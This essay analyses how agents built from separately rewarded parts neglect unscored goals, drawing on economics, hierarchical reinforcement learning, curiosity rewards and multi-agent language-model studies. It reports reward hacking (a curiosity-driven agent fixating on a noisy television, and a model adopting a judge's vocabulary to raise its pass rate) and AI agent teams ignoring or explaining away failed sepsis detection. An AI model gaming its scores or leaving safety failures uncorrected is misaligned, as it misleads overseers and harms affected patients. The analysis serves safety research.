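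His main example has two features, the quality of the stairs, x, and their fit, y. The agent values x + y, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best outcome is 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximises x alone ends with x = 4.25 and y = 0, so its total falls from 6 to 4.25 if it started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each. The same proxy can therefore harm or help the agent, depending on how good its houses already were.

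Neth expresses the difference as two conditions. Under Minimal Balance, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in every best outcome the agent could reach, so maximising the proxy always falls short of the best. Under Actual Balance, some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and any outcome that reduces it to the minimum is worse than today, so maximising the proxy eventually leaves the agent worse off than if it had done nothing. Both starting points satisfy Minimal Balance, but only the better one satisfies Actual Balance.

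Neth proposes these conditions to replace the one behind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem, about unlimited losses. He finds that condition too weak, because it guarantees harm only if an omitted feature can fall far enough, but also too strong, because it excludes any agent for whom there is a limit to how bad things can get. His conditions assume less about the agent's values. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of outcomes, which may have gaps, so the agent need not put an exact number on the value of a house.

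Leaving a feature out of a proxy sometimes does no harm. If x + y can be at most 5 and the agent values x + 2y, its best choice is to put everything into y and leave x at zero. A proxy that counts only y leads to the same choice. So a part that ignores one of the agent's goals harms the whole only if the whole would have put more into that goal.

Measuring what the proxy omits also takes resources. In the main example, pursuing the proxy yields 2.39 less than the best outcome, so an agent does better to keep the proxy if discovering and pursuing its full values would take more than that. It can do better still if it stops raising x in time. An agent that starts with 3 each of x and y can first use its spare resources to raise x to 3.58 without reducing y, for a total of 6.58, almost the best possible. Beyond that point, raising x reduces y by more than the gain is worth.

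Neth calls the corresponding strategy "chill optimization". The agent pursues its best proxy until things start to get worse, then stops and looks for a better one. It has to know only whether its situation is improving, which is easier than measuring each thing it values. But it may be unable to tell even this, because the harm may take years to appear, or things may get worse for an unrelated reason while the proxy is helping. Neth's results also describe only where optimisation ends up, not how soon the harm begins.

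### Whose goal is it?

So far, we have assumed that the house-building agent has the goal of making the stairs fit. But the agent consists of its parts, and if none of them earns anything for the fit, the agent may not have this goal. An observer could say that it wants only good stairs.

One reply is that the goal belongs to the agent's designers, who want houses that are pleasant to live in and don't get them. Neglect is then easy to define, since the designers can inspect a house and complain. But this makes the problem the ordinary one between a principal and an agent, except that the agent has parts. The reply is also little help with agents that nobody designed. If we count evolution as the designer of human beings and reproduction as its goal, a couple who decide not to have children are neglecting that goal, but it would be strange to say that they are neglecting their own.

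The goal could instead be what the agent would endorse on reflection, knowing how its choices turned out. Shefrin and Thaler describe a man who always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and the food smells good. If he phones in his order at three in the afternoon, he orders the right amount, and he knows this about himself. They contrast him with a man who prefers fish for dinner when asked at three but always prefers meat by dinner time. His preferences also change, but he has no reason to choose one dinner over the other. A conflict between two preferences becomes neglect only if there is some reason to treat one of them as correct, and the first man has such a reason because he recognises a bias in his own choices.

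A goal might also belong to a part that has no influence. Neth suggests thinking of the features of an outcome as parties who bargain over fixed resources, with the proxy representing only some of them. Under Minimal Balance, a fair bargain would give something to at least one of the parties left out. Neglect then depends on how the agent distributes influence, and an investigator could in principle look for a part that has none. But the existence of such a part is not enough to show neglect. A smoker who has quit may still have a craving, which is a part of him with an aim and, on most days, no influence, yet few people would say that he is neglecting one of his goals.

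Reflective judgement seems the best of the three for an agent without a designer, because it allows the agent to be wrong about what it is doing and explains why the craving does not count. But some part of the agent must do the judging. If this is a planner that controls the rewards, it can already use them to promote the goal, and it is unclear why anything is neglected, whereas a planner that controls nothing is another part without influence.

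The restaurant shows a way out of this dilemma. The man who over-orders can judge his dinner, but only when it is too late to change the order. Similarly, a coordinator may be able to recognise a bad house once it has walked through the finished rooms, but the stairs subagent gets its computing time on the basis of the drawings. The multitask model requires only that the goal be unmeasured when the reward is set. The goal still belongs to the agent because the agent would judge the result a failure. If training or selection had left no part of the agent that would find fault with a blocked kitchen door, however long it looked, only the designer or the people who live in the house could complain.

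## Has such neglect been seen in agents made of parts?

The house-building agent is imaginary, but engineers have built software whose parts have their own rewards, and some biologists describe the brain in similar terms. Such a system can neglect a goal for two reasons. A stairs subagent may be able to check the kitchen door but skip the check because other work brings more reward. In that case, it should resume checking if the reward for the other work is removed. Or the subagent may lack the information that the door matters, in which case it would block the door under any reward. Only the first case, in which reward diverts effort, is the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

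### A robot that takes the nearer door

Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits a long task into subtasks and trains a separate policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes a method, MAXQ, in which a programmer lists the subtasks and decides when each one ends. The programmer can also attach a pseudo-reward to each possible ending, so that training favours some endings over others.

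In Dietterich's example, a robot starts in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the right one. Each move earns a reward of −1. The first subtask, Exit, ends when the robot leaves the left room by either of two doors, and the pseudo-reward is zero for both. The second subtask takes the robot to the goal, which is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. Suppose the robot starts four moves from the upper door and two from the lower.

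| Door | Moves to leave the room | Moves from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Lower | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Exit's reward covers only the moves inside the left room, so the robot takes the lower door and needs eight moves instead of six.

Dietterich calls such a policy recursively optimal, meaning that each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the highest total reward of all the policies that the hierarchy allows. The loss here comes from Exit's reward, because splitting the task did not rule out the route through the upper door, which is hierarchically optimal. Dietterich cites other hierarchical methods that converge to hierarchically optimal policies.

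He accepts the weaker standard because it lets the robot learn each subtask without considering what comes next. A robot that has learned to leave a room can then use the same policy on every errand. Demski and Garrabrant gave almost the same reason for not giving a subagent the whole goal.

The programmer can repair the example by giving the upper door a pseudo-reward of −2 and the lower door −6. Exit then chooses the upper door, because its total is −6 and the lower door's is −8. But these pseudo-rewards are the total rewards for the rest of the journey from each door, and the programmer has to know them in advance. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses and corrects them after each solution. It always reaches the hierarchically optimal policy, though not always faster than solving the whole problem without subtasks. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of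 Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) mentions another option, which is to include relevant facts, such as the destination, in the subtask's state. A robot with ten destinations might then have to learn ten versions of Exit.

In this case no effort is diverted from the second room. If moves inside the left room carried no penalty, Exit would have no reason to prefer either door, so removing its reward would not make it choose the better one. Exit lacks two numbers, and the robot does well once Exit has them.

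The same maze can produce a more serious failure without any competition between tasks. Suppose the robot can also move back to the left, and the programmer counts the second subtask as complete when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the right room. From most squares a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot walks back into the left room and Exit sends it out again. This repeats forever, with both subtasks succeeding every time. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make in his own experiments. Counting only the goal as success prevents this failure.

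These examples prove that each part of an agent can do its own job perfectly while the agent as a whole falls short. Dietterich constructed them to make that point, so they don't show how often this happens in practice or how much it usually reduces performance.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

Some learning programs have to explore for a long time before they earn any reward, as when the only reward in a maze is at the exit. Engineers often add an internal reward for curiosity. One part of the program predicts what the program will see next, and the part that chooses actions earns a reward whenever the prediction is wrong. This is supposed to make the program seek out places it does not yet understand, but nobody measures whether it learns anything useful there.

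Prediction error is often a good proxy. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reports that programs trained only on curiosity, a reward for prediction error, learned to play many Atari games, perhaps because designers arrange levels so that progress keeps bringing something new. In two-player Pong, two such programs learned to keep rallies going.

The proxy fails when something in the environment is random. If the reward is the surprise at each new image, measured as the negative logarithm of its probability, then even with a perfect predictor the average reward equals the entropy, or randomness, of the images. Suppose that a maze has ten rooms, and that each gives 1 unit of surprise on the first visit, ½ on the second, ¼ on the third and so on. The total reward from the maze can never exceed 20. A television that jumps at random among eight channels gives an average of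 ln 8, or about 2.08, at every step, so ten steps of watching it give more reward than the whole maze ever could. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. It was a common thought experiment until the 2018 study tested it by putting such a television in a maze.

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed curiosity rewards based on prediction error in 1991, and the problem appeared the same year. The first remedy was to reward a fall in the error rather than the error itself, since predictions of noise don't improve. Deepak Pathak and colleagues later restricted the predictions to things that the program's own actions can affect. That works if a television flickers by itself, but fails if the program can control the television with a remote.

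Another remedy, random network distillation, predicts features of the present image instead of the next one. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that this would keep a program from getting stuck at a television with a few preset pictures, but that one showing an endless series of new pictures could trap it forever. The paper treats television-watching as reward hacking and suggests rewarding changes in the prediction error. Suppose the error is 2 in front of the television and 0.1 everywhere else. The program then gains 1.9 when it sits down to watch, gains nothing for each further step of watching, and loses 1.9 when it leaves, so its total reward from the visit is zero. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two other approaches, which reward a program for observations that are hard to reach from where it has already been, or for actions that greatly change its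 surroundings.

The most telling result for multitask theory comes from *Beyond Surprise* (2023), where the program could turn on a television showing white noise at any point in a 3D maze. A program with no curiosity reward scored 0.85. The paper's proposed method, which rewards surprises for being new rather than large, scored 0.9. None of the other curiosity rewards tested beat 0.85, so in this maze, leaving the measured activity unrewarded worked at least as well as rewarding it in any of the usual ways. The program also watched less television under the new method than under the one it was built on.

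This is diverted effort, because the program spends steps watching that it could have spent looking for the exit, and the version without the bonus shows that it could find the exit anyway. But the neglected goal did have its own reward, though a rare one. There is also little sign of conflict between parts. The predictor is trained to reduce the errors that the other part is rewarded for, but a single agent rewarded for surprise would be trapped in the same way. The simpler explanation is that the engineers rewarded the wrong thing.

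*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls robust exploration around such distractions an open problem. It proposes rewarding learning progress, which is close to the 1991 remedy.

### Language models trained role by role

Teams of language models look more like the house-building agent, because engineers often give each copy a job and a score. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), one model writes a program and another writes tests for it. They share a reward based on how many trusted tests the finished program passes, and each also receives a reward for its own role. The coder's is the pass rate of its own code, while the tester's depends on whether a program known to be correct passes its tests.

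The tester's own reward therefore depends on whether its tests are right, but not on whether they catch mistakes. Suppose that very easy tests earn it a full mark of 1 and lead to a finished program that passes 60 percent of the trusted tests. More demanding tests contain some errors and earn it only 0.9, but they help the coder reach 80 percent. The tester does better with the demanding tests only if the shared reward has more than half the weight of its own. If the shared reward has less weight, the formula predicts diverted effort inside a team, but this is not an observed result.

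Engineers disagree about whether roles need their own rewards. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one collective result, with no credit for individual contributions, and lets the agents work out their own roles. It cites earlier work in which agents trained only on a team reward matched more elaborate methods in the game StarCraft, and in which agents playing hide-and-seek divided up the work without being told to. It also cites a 2025 study by Park and colleagues, who found that language models trained together collaborate better than models trained separately. Separate training may lead each model to neglect the team, but the difference could also arise because models that train together get used to each other's habits.

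*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) divides the team's score among its messages using Shapley values, which average how much each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join. If a coder alone would score 0.4, a planner alone 0 and both together 1, the coder's share is 0.7 and the planner's is 0.3. The shares always add up to the team's score, so a message earns no credit for helping with something that score leaves out.

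Rewarding a behaviour does not guarantee that it will appear, either. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) trains models to discuss a problem, with separate rewards for sharing information, for requesting it and for each model's private answer. Early in training a model may hardly ever ask a useful question, so the method adds a few demonstrations. Someone who saw only the lack of useful questions might blame a badly chosen reward, when the model had not yet learned which behaviour earns it.

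All of these are methods for training teams, so they are weak evidence that any role neglected anything. A direct test would train the same team twice, once with role rewards and once without, and track something valuable that is unrewarded in both runs.

### Neglect without any role rewards

Teams can neglect a goal even when nobody scores the roles. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model, using the same programming jobs. In the team, a project manager divided each job into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders. The agents shared a goal, and none had a reason to work against the others.

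One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal required treating at least 27 people. That raised the average cost to at least $1,445, so no program could meet both goals.

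The teams sacrificed more safety than the single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. On a second job, a news recommender meant to attract views while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

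Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, seen in experiments where bystanders are slower to help when others are present. They had a language model read the transcripts of each run and note whether any agent tested the finished program, whether any noticed that it was missing patients, and whether any tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams of nine agents did each of these less often than a single agent, although they had more chances to. The researchers then compared the ordinary team with several other ways of organising the work, before and after accounting for these three behaviours.

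| Organisation | Gain in sepsis cases caught, in points | Gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with one agent in charge of safety | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a shared safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both the agent and the document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears once the three behaviours are held fixed. The document seems to work differently, probably by making each coder more cautious within its own module. Having the agents review each other's code did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

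These agents had no role rewards to divert them from safety. They knew the goal, since the team had been given it and the same model acted on it when working alone. Some never ran the finished program, so they did not know that it was failing. Others saw the failure and left it to a colleague or explained it away. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model does not cover this, because its workers never have to work out whose job a task is. An earlier reward may have caused the neglect. Srinivasan and colleagues note that developers train models to follow specifications closely, which may teach them to stay within an assigned module, but the experiment does not test this.

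A team that catches fewer cases also spends less money, so the difference is neglect only if the single agent struck the right balance, as the researchers assume. The model that read the transcripts knew how each run had ended before it started reading. It had to quote evidence for every judgement, but it may still have looked harder for lapses in the runs that went badly, which would make the three behaviours seem to explain more than they do. On the news recommender, these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one of the five models. All five models came from Anthropic.

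### Dopamine as a proxy for value

Biology has possible examples that are older than software. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that one mechanism, which they call proxy failure, links Goodhart's law in economics to similar effects in ecology and the brain. A regulator, their word for the principal, pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. Pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and can be raised in ways that do not serve the goal. The agents need not be conscious or even active.

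In the brain, the goal is the person's wellbeing or fitness. The regulator is a circuit that selects which behaviour gets priority, and the agents are neural representations of possible actions, which compete for attention, energy and time. Dopamine, a chemical messenger, is one of the brain's proxies for value. Unexpected rewards trigger bursts of dopamine, which strengthen the connections that represent whatever led to the reward. An addictive drug raises the dopamine signal directly. The brain then overvalues anything connected with the drug, while its general sensitivity to dopamine falls, and other activities get less priority.

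Suppose that a person's attention is divided in proportion to the dopamine signal, and that meals produce a signal of 2, friends 3 and work 5. A drug with a signal of 10 takes half of the person's attention. If the other signals then halve, and the person increases the dose to keep the drug's signal at 10, the drug takes two thirds. Friends, who got 30 percent before the drug, now get 10 percent. This can happen without any part of the process choosing to neglect them, just as no version of the stairs part chose to neglect the kitchen when the coordinator divided computing time by score.

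So the resources are diverted, but by selection among parts without aims. John and colleagues themselves say that the parts cannot game the system. They describe the facts about addiction as well established and only their interpretation as new, so those facts cannot be used to choose between their interpretation and others. Taking a drug is also more like manipulating a measure than neglecting an unmeasured task. Many people exposed to the same signals keep their habits under control, which John and colleagues attribute partly to conscious effort and partly to law and social pressure.

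The journal published twenty commentaries with the article, and several dispute the goal it assigns to the brain. George Ainslie, the psychiatrist whose account of self-control appeared earlier, objects that evolution is too slow to set the goals people actually pursue. He argues that those goals have to come from reward, and that addictions use the same reward process as sensible choices. In his view, an addiction is distinguished by a temporary preference for it. If somebody wanted a drug as steadily as other people want a career, only its eventual effect on evolutionary fitness would distinguish it from an ordinary goal. His account also doesn't require any part of the brain to work against the whole.

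Tuomas Pernu argues that failure depends on the point of view. An addict's dopamine system is working as it should, and has failed only relative to the whole person and her long-term plans. Peter Nonacs makes a similar point about peahens that choose colourful mates over healthier ones. The choice is a mistake if the goal is healthy sons but not if it is grandchildren, because colourful sons attract more mates. Jonathan Bartlett worries that without a rule for identifying goals, an investigator can invent them. He recommends a criterion by Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich, who count a process as goal-directed if it uses the system's energy and helps keep the system going.

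John and colleagues reply that no single goal is the correct one, and that anyone who reports a proxy failure has to say which regulator, goal and agent they mean. This is a fair answer to Pernu and Nonacs. But if investigators can choose the goal, they can easily find a part of the brain that fails some goal, and doing so establishes little about whether the person is neglecting a goal of their own.

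Their reply also separates open proxy failure, where the proxy was poor from the start, from closed proxy failure, where pursuing the proxy makes the proxy itself worse. Relying more on the proxy may help when the failure is open but usually does harm when it is closed. Dietterich's robot is an open case, because the nearer door was a poor guide from the first trip and doesn't get worse with use. Addiction looks like a closed case, because drug use weakens the link between dopamine and everything else that used to produce it.

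Conflict between parts is clearest in biology where the parts reproduce. Selfish genetic elements are stretches of DNA that spread to more than their fair share of an organism's offspring. A cancer cell multiplies at the expense of the body it belongs to. The reward in these cases is clear, because a cell that divides faster leaves more copies of itself. Those copies eventually depend on the body's survival, but this affects them too late to change which cells outcompete the others inside that body. Cancer fits the multitask model only loosely, because a cancer cell never divided its effort between growth and the good of the body in response to a payment.

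## How could an agent protect goals its parts are not rewarded for?

When a part puts less effort into an unscored goal because of how it is rewarded, rather than because it lacks information, the remedies employers use are worth trying. But unlike an employee, a part cannot resign, and a coordinator can measure its computing time to the second.

The stairs subagent provides a common basis for comparison. It has ten minutes to divide between its score (t1) and the fit (t2), and the house is worth t1 × t2, which is at most 25.

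### Weaker rewards

As the earlier calculation showed, a weaker reward helps only if the subagent already gives the fit some weight. The same rule holds when training penalises the subagent for changing its behaviour. Suppose engineers train it to maximise its reward minus β times its divergence from its earlier behaviour. A larger β then has the same effect as a weaker reward. *Q-Probe* (2024), a paper on steering language models, gives the best policy for this objective. This policy multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

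Let β = 1, and suppose that skipping a check of the kitchen door earns 1 and checking it earns 0. A subagent that used to check in 90 percent of its designs will still check in 77 percent. One that used to check in 1 percent will check in 0.4 percent, and one that never checked will not start, however weak the reward for skipping is.

Weakening a subagent's reward can do harm if the coordinator also uses scores to distribute computing time. Suppose ten parts with equal scores share 100 minutes, and the coordinator then counts the stairs subagent's score at half. If the subagent puts a weight of 0.25 on the fit, it now spends a third of its time on the fit instead of a fifth. But its time drops from ten minutes to 5.3, so the value of the house falls from 16 to 6.2. If the subagent had kept its ten minutes, the house would be worth 22. The coordinator therefore needs another way to distribute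 time before it weakens the reward, and it may then lose a useful guide to which parts deserve more time.

### Limits on how hard a part optimises

A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. A coordinator can encourage this by rewarding a pass and giving nothing extra for higher scores. A comment on the essay *when to use quantilization* applies the idea to teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Good teachers who care about real learning can expect to pass without drilling their students, but weak teachers will drill to improve their chances. Similarly, if two subagents have ten minutes each, and one needs four to pass while the other needs nine, the first has six minutes left for the fit and the second has one. Even the first will spend that time on the fit only if it cares about the fit or does what the coordinator asks.

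Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation, a more formal version of satisficing, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks them by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so with q = 0.1 the expected hidden harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution.

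Suppose the scores of the subagent's earlier designs are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The top 1 percent score so well only because their stairs run across the kitchen doorway, and the house loses 200 points for a blocked door.

| How the subagent chooses | Average score | Chance of a blocked door | Score minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its earlier designs | 50 | 1% | 48 |
| Random choice from the top 20% | 90 | 5% | 80 |
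| Random choice from the top 10% | 95 | 10% | 75 |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 99.5 | 100% | −100.5 |
| Takes the highest score | 100 | 100% | −100 |

Here quantilisation lowers the score by ten points and avoids most of the harm. The best fraction is 20 percent, but the coordinator could not calculate this without knowing how often its parts block doors and how much harm a blocked door does.

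This example suits quantilisation because blocked doors are rare among the earlier designs, but ordinary neglect may be common. Suppose instead that the time spent on scored work in each earlier design was equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 10 minutes, and that more scored work always earned a higher score. Copying these designs produces houses worth 16.7 on average. Choosing from the top-scoring tenth means spending at least nine minutes on scored work, which lowers the average to 4.7. The best quantiliser chooses from the top 75 percent and averages 18.75, only slightly more than copying.

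Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also depends on how good the unscored part of an action can be. If there is no upper limit, the base distribution may do well only because of a few actions with huge unscored benefits, and a quantiliser could drop those actions because their scores are modest. If unscored benefits are unlimited but unscored harm is limited, either copying the base distribution or fully optimising the score has a better guarantee than quantilising.

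Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line but was scored on how far to the right it was, so the full optimiser stayed on the right-hand hill. Quantilisers achieved more of the true goal than the full optimisers in all three tasks. They beat plain copying only in a task with a hopping robot. They did somewhat worse than copying in the other two, including a pinball game, which was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee.

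A simpler experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) placed programs on a grid. One square appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing, and between one and four other squares were worth 0.9. An ordinary learning program spent almost all its time on the false square. The quantiliser observed a similar reward but earned a much higher true reward, though with more variation.

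Long tasks weaken the protection. If each of three choices can become ten times as likely, a particular sequence of three can become a thousand times as likely. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but it assumes that the hidden costs are independent.

Another risk is that a part told only to do well enough will create a helper that maximises the score. MIRI points out that a quantiliser avoids this if such delegation is rare enough in its base distribution.

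Training with a penalty for change also limits optimisation. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) rewards each answer by its rank among the answers the earlier model would give. When the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, training makes only the top 23 percent of those answers more likely. That share falls to 5 percent at β = 0.01 and 1 percent at β = 0.001.

Any limit of this kind protects better against errors far from a part's earlier behaviour than against errors close to it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues this using a mathematical framework and small numerical examples. The paper also describes a deployed system in which a change to a model's instructions raised one pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The model had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying defects. Capping the length of such changes might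 not help, because a single line of instructions can change a model's behaviour substantially.

### Separate parts for separate work

The coordinator could give the scored work to a strongly rewarded part, and give the unscored work of making the pieces fit together to another part with a weak reward or none. This keeps the reward for the scored work from drawing the same part away from the unscored work. An employer who separates tasks can also pay workers less to compensate them for risk, but the coordinator gets no such saving if its parts do not mind risk.

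Giving the fit to a separate part works only if the two parts do not compete for the same resource. If the coordinator distributes minutes by score, the part that handles the fit gets none, because it has no score. If the coordinator reserves five minutes for each part, the house can reach its full value of 25. The part without a score must also be willing to use its five minutes on the fit. Like the remodeller on a fixed wage, it must prefer following its instructions to doing nothing, but it need not prefer the fit to the score.

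The work must also be separable. Suppose both tasks require knowing where the beams and doors are, and finding out takes two minutes. A single part does the search once and can divide the other eight minutes evenly between the tasks, producing a house worth 16. If two parts both do the search, each has three minutes left, and the house is worth 9. A single part that gives the fit a weight of only 0.25 still does better, at 10.2. Separate parts do better here only if the single part gives the fit very little weight, or if the two parts can share what they find.

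Assigning a goal to a separate part can help even without special rewards, as it did when Srinivasan and colleagues put one agent in charge of safety. That agent was one of the team's existing nine, so the team gave up some other work.

### Narrower jobs

Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that an employer can ban an activity but cannot limit the time spent on it, but a coordinator can often limit that time. If the stairs subagent needs a particular simulator to raise its score, the coordinator can turn the simulator off after five minutes. The subagent then gains nothing by neglecting the fit, so a slight concern for the fit, or an instruction, is enough to produce an even split. The coordinator does not need to measure the fit, but it must be able to tell which computation raises the score.

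The limit lowers performance when houses differ. Suppose a house with an unusual staircase is worth t1² × t2. The best split is 6.7 minutes on the score and 3.3 on the fit, for a value of 148. With a five-minute limit the value is at most 125, about 16 percent less. That is still much better than the value of zero from an unrestricted subagent with no concern for the fit. If the coordinator can recognise unusual houses in advance, it can raise the limit for them.

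The agent can also restrict which designs the subagent may choose, for example to a catalogue of staircases that leave room for a door. This prevents a known mistake even if the subagent doesn't care about it. But the catalogue may not contain a good staircase for a narrow house, and whoever compiles it has to think of the door beforehand.

### A stake in what happens later

A subagent cannot own a house the way a contractor owns his machine, but the coordinator can give the subagent credit later, after people have lived in the house for some time. The subagent's reward is then t1 + s × t1 × t2, where s is the weight of the later credit.

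| Weight on later value, s | Minutes on the score | Minutes on the fit | Value of the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 18.75 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 24.75 |

A small stake may therefore have no effect. If the subagent values a reward 20 percent less for each year of delay, it values credit that arrives after ten years at about 11 percent of immediate credit, which is barely enough to change its behaviour. A subagent that exists for only one house will not be there to receive the credit, so the coordinator has to apply it to whatever produces the next stairs subagent, such as a set of instructions or a trained model.

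Noise in the later result slows learning, though it does not require a risk premium as it would with a contractor. If the standard deviation of the noise is ten times as large, it takes about a hundred times as many houses to detect the same difference between two designs. The coordinator also has to work out whether a complaint is due to the stairs or the kitchen. Another approach is to give all the parts one shared reward, which avoids dividing the credit but gives each part less information about what its own work achieved.

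Giving a part a stake in one outcome doesn't protect other outcomes. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a third task that benefits the principal but not the agent, such as a sales representative's work promoting new products. An independent representative who owns the goodwill of her customers will still spend no time promoting new products. They use this to explain Erin Anderson's finding that firms are more likely to employ their own sales staff when such work is important. Similarly, a stairs subagent with a stake in how well its stairs last has no reason to leave useful notes for the part that plans the plumbing.

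### Multiplying goals instead of adding them

When the coordinator chooses between plans, it has to combine several goals into one ranking. An ordinary average lets a large gain on one goal make up for the complete neglect of another, but a geometric average (the square root of the product when there are two goals) does not.

Suppose that each minute on the stairs adds 3 to their quality and each minute on the fit adds 1 to its quality.

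| Minutes on the fit | Quality of the stairs | Quality of the fit | Ordinary average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 1 | 27 | 1 | 14 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 8.7 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 5.2 |

The ordinary average is highest with no time spent on the fit, while the geometric average is highest with five minutes. Five minutes would still be best for the geometric average if a minute on the stairs added 30, because multiplying one quality by a constant changes every plan's geometric average by the same proportion. With unequal weights, the best plan divides the time in proportion to them, so every goal gets some time, but a goal with a weight of 0.1 gets only one minute out of ten.

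John Nash proposed a similar rule for bargaining, which selects the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains. Applying this rule is one way to carry out Neth's suggestion to treat features of an outcome as bargainers.

If the agent really does value the two qualities by their ordinary average, using the geometric average makes it accept an average of 10 instead of 15, a loss of a third. The rule also fails when one quality must be zero. On a plot so narrow that no staircase fits well, every plan scores zero, and the coordinator cannot tell good stairs from bad. It could avoid this by adding a constant to both qualities. Adding 1 hardly changes the best plan, but adding 20 removes the floor and puts all ten minutes back into the stairs.

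Above all, the coordinator needs some measurement of the fit, because without one the product contains only the stairs. A measurement that is always half the true value works as well as an exact one, but one that responds to something other than the fit may not. For example, if good stairs also raise the measurement of the fit by half their own quality, the geometric average is highest when the subagent spends no time on the fit.

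### Combining the work of differently rewarded parts

A coordinator can also combine what its parts produce instead of choosing one plan. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) ask when this achieves something a single part could not. In their model, a designer gives copies of one AI model different rewards and different amounts of computation. The rewards can depend only on broad features of the output, so they leave out some of what the designer cares about.

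One of their examples applies to the house. Suppose a part has one minute and there are two scores, one for the stairs and one for the kitchen. A minute of real work on either raises its score by 1, while a minute spent polishing the drawings raises both scores by 0.6. The designer wants half a minute of real work on each. A single part that does this scores 0.5 on both, but it could score 0.6 on both by polishing for the whole minute, so it will polish under any reward that rises with the scores.

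Two separate parts, each rewarded for only one score, will do real work, because real work raises that score by 1 and polishing raises it by only 0.6. The designer gets the desired mix by averaging their outputs. If polishing raised each score by 0.4, a single part rewarded for both would be enough, and if it raised each by more than 1, even the separate parts would polish.

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that combining copies' outputs can achieve more than any single reward only if the combined output meets one of two conditions. Either no copy could produce it alone, or, for each copy, it includes a characteristic missing from that copy's output or moves away from a capability limit that the copy had reached. The first condition is always sufficient, but changes of the second kind must meet a stricter condition. They also prove that this stricter condition identifies exactly when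 combining can help for at least some set of features.

Whether combining the models' outputs helps depends on how the designer combines them. If the models face no capability limits, keeping only what the outputs have in common never helps, however good or bad the rewards are. It can help if a model cannot produce good work without some unwanted material. Suppose one copy produces a unit of good work with a unit of one flaw, and another produces a unit of good work with a unit of a different flaw. Keeping only what they share removes both flaws, but the copies have used four units of effort to produce one unit of good work. Adding the outputs together can help even without capability limits, and it need not waste any effort.

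They also tested language models on the small task of listing research papers. The designer wanted a mix of complexity theory and macroeconomics but could name only the broader fields of computer science theory and economics. Combining lists from two prompts gave 43 percent complexity theory and 47 percent macroeconomics, while the closest single prompt gave 74 percent complexity theory and no macroeconomics. Combining lists made up for the vague request here. When the prompt could name the exact topics, one model produced both in roughly equal amounts. The advantage of combining was much smaller in tests of the other two mechanisms. A language model judged the papers' topics from their titles alone.

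Adding the parts' outputs or taking the smallest of them cannot supply something that every part leaves out, because the result is still zero. The designer has to know about each goal and get at least one part to pursue it. If every part of the house-building agent ignores the kitchen door, neither method will produce a plan that checks it.
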